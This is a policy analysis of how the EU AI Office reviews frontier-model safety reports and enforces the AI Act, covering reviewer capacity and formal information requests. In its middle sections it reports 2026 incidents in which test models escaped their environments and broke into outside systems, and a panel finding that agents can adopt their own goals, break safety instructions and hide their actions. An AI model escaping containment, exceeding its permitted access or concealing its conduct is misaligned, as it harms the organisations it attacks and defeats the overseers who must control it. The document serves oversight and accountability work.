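An external evaluator can do some of the AI Office's work well. In the cyber example, the hardest premise to check from the report alone was that the provider's testers had brought out the model's full ability. If a competent external evaluator had tried for a month with its own tools and reached 13%, the provider's 12% would be much more believable. If the evaluator had reached 30%, the Office would know to start by questioning how the provider tested the model.

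But the evaluator usually answers a narrower question than the AI Office must answer. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI asked for improvements to the method but did not ask whether releasing the model was wise. An evaluator could confirm the 12% without considering whether a limit of 20% was safe or whether the provider had overlooked a scenario. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessment as a complement to a company's internal processes, and its report on the subject does not cover assessments of regulatory compliance.

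The AI Office could rely on these reports much more if it knew what the evaluator asked for but didn't receive, how long the evaluator worked, who paid for the work, and what the provider changed in the text. The Office could learn most of this by talking to the evaluator for an hour.

The AI Office should also avoid counting the same experts several times. The people who can test a model for advanced cyber abilities may be in demand as external evaluators, as contractors for the Commission and as members of the Scientific Panel. But panel members can't have a contract with a provider that could affect their independence. The Commission also has to consider recent contracts with any provider before it appoints an expert to evaluate a model, so an organisation that works for OpenAI this year may be unavailable to the AI Office next year.

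### How much time is there for each report?

The number of Model Reports and the number of people who review them are not public, so this calculation is only an illustration. If 20 of the roughly 40 people in the safety unit review reports, and each works 200 days a year, they have 4,000 person-days a year. If 40 reports and updates arrive that year, each can get 100 person-days.

Forty may be too low for 2026. Anthropic alone has released at least eight named models this year, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2. Not all of these needed a new Model Report, but most of them probably needed at least an update. If eight signatories each sent ten reports and updates, the AI Office would receive 80. Ten is probably too many for most of the eight, so 80 is a high estimate.

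The reviewers also can't spend all their time on reports, because they have to follow up incidents, write guidance, organise workshops and help with legal cases. The table shows what happens if this other work takes half of their time.

| Scenario | Reviewers | Time spent on reports | Reports and updates per year | Person-days for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | All | 40 | 100 |
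| More releases | 20 | All | 80 | 50 |
| More releases and other duties | 20 | Half | 80 | 25 |
| The whole safety unit reviews | 40 | Half | 80 | 50 |
| Pour Demain's 160 staff all review | 160 | Half | 80 | 200 |

Twenty-five days is plenty of time for a reviewer to do the checks on paper: looking for missing parts, redoing the arithmetic, comparing the report with the previous one and drawing up questions. Software could speed up some of this.

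It isn't enough for a serious outside review. METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report took about ten weeks, which is 50 person-days if two people worked on it half-time. That review covered one kind of danger. A Model Report covers at least four, so the same effort for each would take at least 200 person-days. METR finished the first draft of its Opus 4.6 review in two weeks, which suggests that reviewers get faster once they know a company's arguments. But METR didn't rerun the company's tests for either review.

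A single check can take weeks of staff time. Reading every session of the automated audit of Mythos Preview would take one person about 48 days. Two people from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, or 30 person-days for one set of safeguards.

The AI Office therefore can't examine every report in depth, but it doesn't have to. In the busiest scenario, 20 reviewers would have 2,000 days for reports. Spending ten days on each of the 80 documents would take 800 days and leave 1,200. That is enough for six thorough reviews of 200 days each, so six of the eight signatories could expect one every year.

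The Office should probably choose most of these six by risk, picking cases such as a model close to its limit or a report with a suspicious gap. It could choose the other one or two at random, so that no provider could be sure an unremarkable report would escape attention. Providers would then have a reason to count refusals properly in every report, because their logs might be read.

The calculation treats all reviewers as interchangeable, but they have different expertise. If only two people in the unit can judge a biology test, they may be overworked in a month when the cybersecurity specialists have time to spare. Hiring a few specialists in the understaffed field could then help more than hiring the same number of generalists, and the Scientific Panel could fill some gaps in the meantime.

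Extra staff also can't remove every delay. A review of 200 person-days takes five people eight weeks, and the public may have been using the model since the day the report arrived. The provider might even have replaced the model by the time the review is finished. The findings would still be useful if the provider tested the next model in the same way.

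## What has the AI Office checked so far?

The AI Office has asked providers many questions, but the Commission has not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any formal proceedings or any fine. For a year, the Office talked with providers and read what they chose to send. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, and in early December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It may have done more than is publicly known, because its exchanges with providers are largely confidential.

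### The year without powers

According to the European Commission, the AI Office received information from providers during that first year and held technical compliance dialogues to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many Model Reports arrived, how complete they were or what it thought of them. "Received information" could refer to Model Reports, Frameworks, notifications about the compute threshold or answers to informal questions.

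If the dialogues were meant to improve providers' practices, the Office presumably saw something to improve. Outsiders can't tell what it was, or whether any provider repeated a test or delayed a release as a result. The clearest public evidence comes from a July 2026 meeting, where the Office told signatories to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. That was general advice about Frameworks, not a check of the evidence for a particular model.

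The Office also needed a company's consent to use its model. In May 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily offered access. The American radio station KFGO reported that talks with Anthropic were going well but had not reached that stage. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that the Commission had not yet decided who would get the access OpenAI had offered. Regnier named the AI Office, its parent department and the cybersecurity agency ENISA as candidates.

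This access might not have helped anyone check a Model Report. OpenAI sent the Commission a letter about an "EU Cyber Action Plan", under which OpenAI would share defensive tools with trusted users. Someone who uses a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's network will learn something about the model's abilities, but not whether the provider's tests were good or whether its safeguards work for ordinary customers.

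### How the Office heard about the summer incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

An international review of the OpenAI case followed in September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. The panel concluded that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their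 own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

A Model Report must cover loss of control, so these findings are relevant to arguments that providers may already have sent to the AI Office. If a provider's justification assumed that its test environments were secure, the incidents gave it a reason to revisit that assumption. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses can require a provider to update its Model Report. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic updated any Model Report afterwards.

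Accounts differ on how the EU found out. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) quotes a Commission official who said that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The official expected more information from them and left open whether the Commission would follow up formally. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (Euractiv, August) links to an earlier Euractiv story about OpenAI notifying the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face hack.

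According to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, also called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The Commission probably did hear from the companies first. The officials were in a better position to know than Benifei, although they also had an interest in appearing well informed. Benifei sits in Parliament and may have been describing how he and most other people in Brussels found out. But the official's phrase "before they become public" could mean a week or an hour before. None of these reports says when either company contacted the Commission, so outsiders can't compare the timing with the five days the Code allows for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

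In both accounts, the company supplied the information. Neither the officials nor Benifei suggested that the AI Office had discovered an incident itself, and it probably couldn't have done so from a Model Report.

A company can also give incomplete information honestly. Anthropic reported three cases in July but didn't find the fourth until August. If the Office had asked on 31 July how many such cases there were, Anthropic would have honestly but wrongly answered three. To judge a number like this, the Office needs to know which logs the company searched and how.

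### The first formal requests

The requests of 24 August were the Commission's first use of its new powers over model providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv attributes that number to separate questions about copyright, so readers can infer little about safety from it.

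The number of companies that received the safety questions is not public. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, but didn't name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

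Virkkunen discussed security, external evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. A complete Model Report should already contain a lot of information about the first two and some about the third.

| What the Office asked about | What a Model Report should already contain | What a written answer would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How providers protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by an AI | The provider's security measures and any available reports from outside security reviewers | Whether the measures would stop a skilled attacker |
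| How much access external evaluators get, and what happens to outside safety recommendations | Available evaluators' reports, and whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision to proceed | Whether the evaluators asked for more than they got |
| How providers monitor the use of a model once it is public | How people use the model, and the safeguards with their limitations | How much misuse the monitoring misses |

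It would be easy to conclude from this overlap that the Model Reports were incomplete. They may have been, but there are other explanations.

Some recipients probably don't have to send Model Reports yet, or at all, because they haven't signed the Code or their models came out before August 2025. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office did not send requests to every provider because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. This suggests that the Office mostly asked the companies it knew least about.

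Mätzler also infers from the requests that the Office expected providers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative and checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as having systemic risk. If the Office had to ask about these basics, it may not have had a reliable list of the models it was supposed to supervise.

The Office may also have wanted answers because it could more easily punish companies if those answers were misleading. Asking the same questions would help it compare companies whose Model Reports follow different formats.

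The AI Office did not send its written questions to the providers it already knew well, and those companies may have answered the same questions only informally. If so, the Office would have written answers from companies it barely knew but only informal ones from some of the companies whose models matter most. It could avoid this by sending the familiar companies a short request to confirm their earlier answers in writing.

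It is not entirely clear how hard the Commission was pressing. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for its silence only after that. This procedure fits the title "Simple request for information" better than it fits the wording of the Act. Mätzler warns providers that the request was less simple than its title suggests, and credits the Office with having "done its homework".

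### OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the public learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported this on the 9th. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) attributes the news to an interview with Virkkunen, who also said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information. She did not name them, and the article doesn't specify whether the questions they received were about safety, copyright or both. For a company without a Model Report, a request may be the Office's main source of information.

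On the same day, Virkkunen opened the Scientific Panel's special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes from her remarks there and from her speech in Dublin on 14 October. She told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation and the monitoring of use. In Dublin, she listed the same three topics without naming any company.

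In August she had described the security questions as mainly about theft, but by October she was emphasising escape. The Office may have asked about both from the beginning, or it may have added questions after the incidents.

A provider's written assurance about escape is weak evidence by itself. In June, Anthropic might honestly have answered that its test environments were closed, because it didn't know that some were connected to the internet by mistake. The Office would learn more from a list of the tests in which a model could run code and the network logs for a few tests that the Office picks, because a single unexplained outside connection in those logs would refute the assurance.

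It's also unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic got their requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. But the topics in Virkkunen's October speeches match those of the August requests, so the October news may partly have been that these two companies were among the original recipients. The Office moved from informal talks to a formal demand less than four weeks after the Reuters report if it sent them requests on 24 August, or more than two months after the report if it waited until October.

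Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Euronews reported that the Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not independently verified this.

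That is the closest the Office has come to publicly judging a provider's documents, but the documents were about the incidents, and there is no indication that they were Model Reports. They may also have been accurate but "insufficient". The companies may have sent an honest summary when the Office needed the logs, or explained what the model did but not why nobody noticed. If the report is accurate, though, it shows that the Office can't always get what it needs through dialogue. Two signatories were cooperating on a serious and widely known incident, but the Office still had to formally demand the information, and it may not have received it even now.

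### More questions in November

The Commission then asked both companies for more information, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, which quotes a spokesperson. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

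These questions are better than a general one about security because the Office can compare most of the answers with other evidence. The organisations that the models attacked presumably have their own records and have no obvious reason to downplay the incident. The Office can't use Article 91 to compel them to answer, but it can ask. Their help might settle the question about effects in the EU, where public claims go beyond the known facts. In a November open letter, which Uuk also summarises, Pour Demain and two other groups state that AI systems attacked European IT systems, but according to Stanciuc, the Commission was still asking the companies whether any EU-based organisations had been hit.

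Claims about changed practices are also fairly easy to check from documents. If a company says that it now assesses the risk of escape differently, the change should appear in its Framework, with an entry in the changelog. It is harder to check whether the new practice works. A company could show that its monitoring now catches a replay of the July incident, but the same monitoring could still miss a model that escapes another way.

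The number of incidents is the hardest answer to verify, as the fourth Anthropic case shows. An organisation may not know what attacked it. The Office could ask each company to describe how it searched for incidents, then choose a few more searches for the company to run on the same logs.

The question about monitoring is the most relevant to future Model Reports. A provider that relies on reading its model's chain of thought has a weaker case if the model writes down less of its reasoning. The Code already requires providers to report such changes in the risk landscape, so the Office may have asked for information it should receive anyway, though perhaps months later.

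### What the companies have said

OpenAI and Anthropic have said very little in public about the requests. Neither replied immediately when Bloomberg asked for comment in December. Both have answered the Commission, however, rather than refuse on the ground that the Act exempts research. Lawyers have raised that argument, and either company could still use it to contest a fine.

Both companies seem to have been fairly cooperative. According to the Commission, they came forward before the news was public. They also handed over documents before they had to, though the Office apparently found them inadequate. A company that cooperates in this way can reasonably ask the Office to question it before demanding access to its model.

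Virkkunen has been less friendly. In the interview that Inside IT reported, she suggested that some industry warnings about AI destroying humanity could be marketing, and added that a company which calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Under the Code, however, a signatory may release a model that would be very dangerous without safeguards if it can show that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Virkkunen also saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they hadn't tested enough. She may have had particular Model Reports in mind, but she gave no example.

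### Possible formal proceedings

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

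If that statement is complete, the Office has not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models in connection with the incidents. The statement doesn't rule out informal testing or tests of another provider's model. According to Uuk, the Office updated the Advisory Forum on 16 November about its enforcement, so the Forum's members may know more than the public.

Formal proceedings would probably reveal more about how the Office checks evidence than the past 16 months have. Before any fine, the company would see the evidence against it and look for mistakes in the Office's reading of the logs. Outsiders might see only a short summary, but they would see much more of the Office's reasoning if a final decision went to court.

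The Commission could pursue a case about the summer incidents without examining much of the Model Reports. For example, it could prove that a company secured its test network badly without checking whether the company's cyber evaluation used good tasks or whether its safety margin was wide enough.

### Talk first or test first?

The European Commission sees technical dialogues as a way to assess compliance and to help providers comply. In its view, the start of enforcement did not change this, and if anything it planned to hold more dialogues.

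There is a good case for the AI Office talking to a company before making a legal demand, because many gaps in a report are accidental and a phone call is quicker. METR had no legal powers, but its questions about Anthropic's first sabotage report led the company to discover that one of its assumptions was doubtful. Companies may also volunteer less information if every admission brings a formal case, although the Act obliges them to report serious incidents regardless.

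Critics think the Office has been too slow. Uuk reports that Axel Voss said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast developments. The open letter to the European Council urges EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its requests with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

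Voss's complaint about speed is partly justified. The Office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, which is quick for a public authority. More than three months later it was still reading answers, and a new model can be out of date in that time. If no one at the company tried better tools on the hacking tasks, the Office can't find out what those tools would do by sending more letters.

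For the summer incidents, however, the AI Office probably needs logs and internal messages more urgently than access to the models. Those records can answer the main questions, which are what the models did, which controls failed and when staff noticed. Running a model again could help show whether it would attack outsiders if it got another chance, and AISI's simulations with Mythos 5 show that such work can be informative. But those simulations followed an accident in AISI's own tests, and a regulator that had never run such an evaluation would take a real risk by starting with a model known for breaking out.

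The critics have a stronger case on ordinary Model Reports. Before it has to test a model in an emergency, the Office will need practice arranging access, choosing experts and checking whether its own test environment is secure. It could start with a model already on the market and a modest question, such as whether better tools raise the score on one set of harmless cyber tasks. That would avoid the dispute about unreleased models and give the Office a first result of its own to compare with a provider's.
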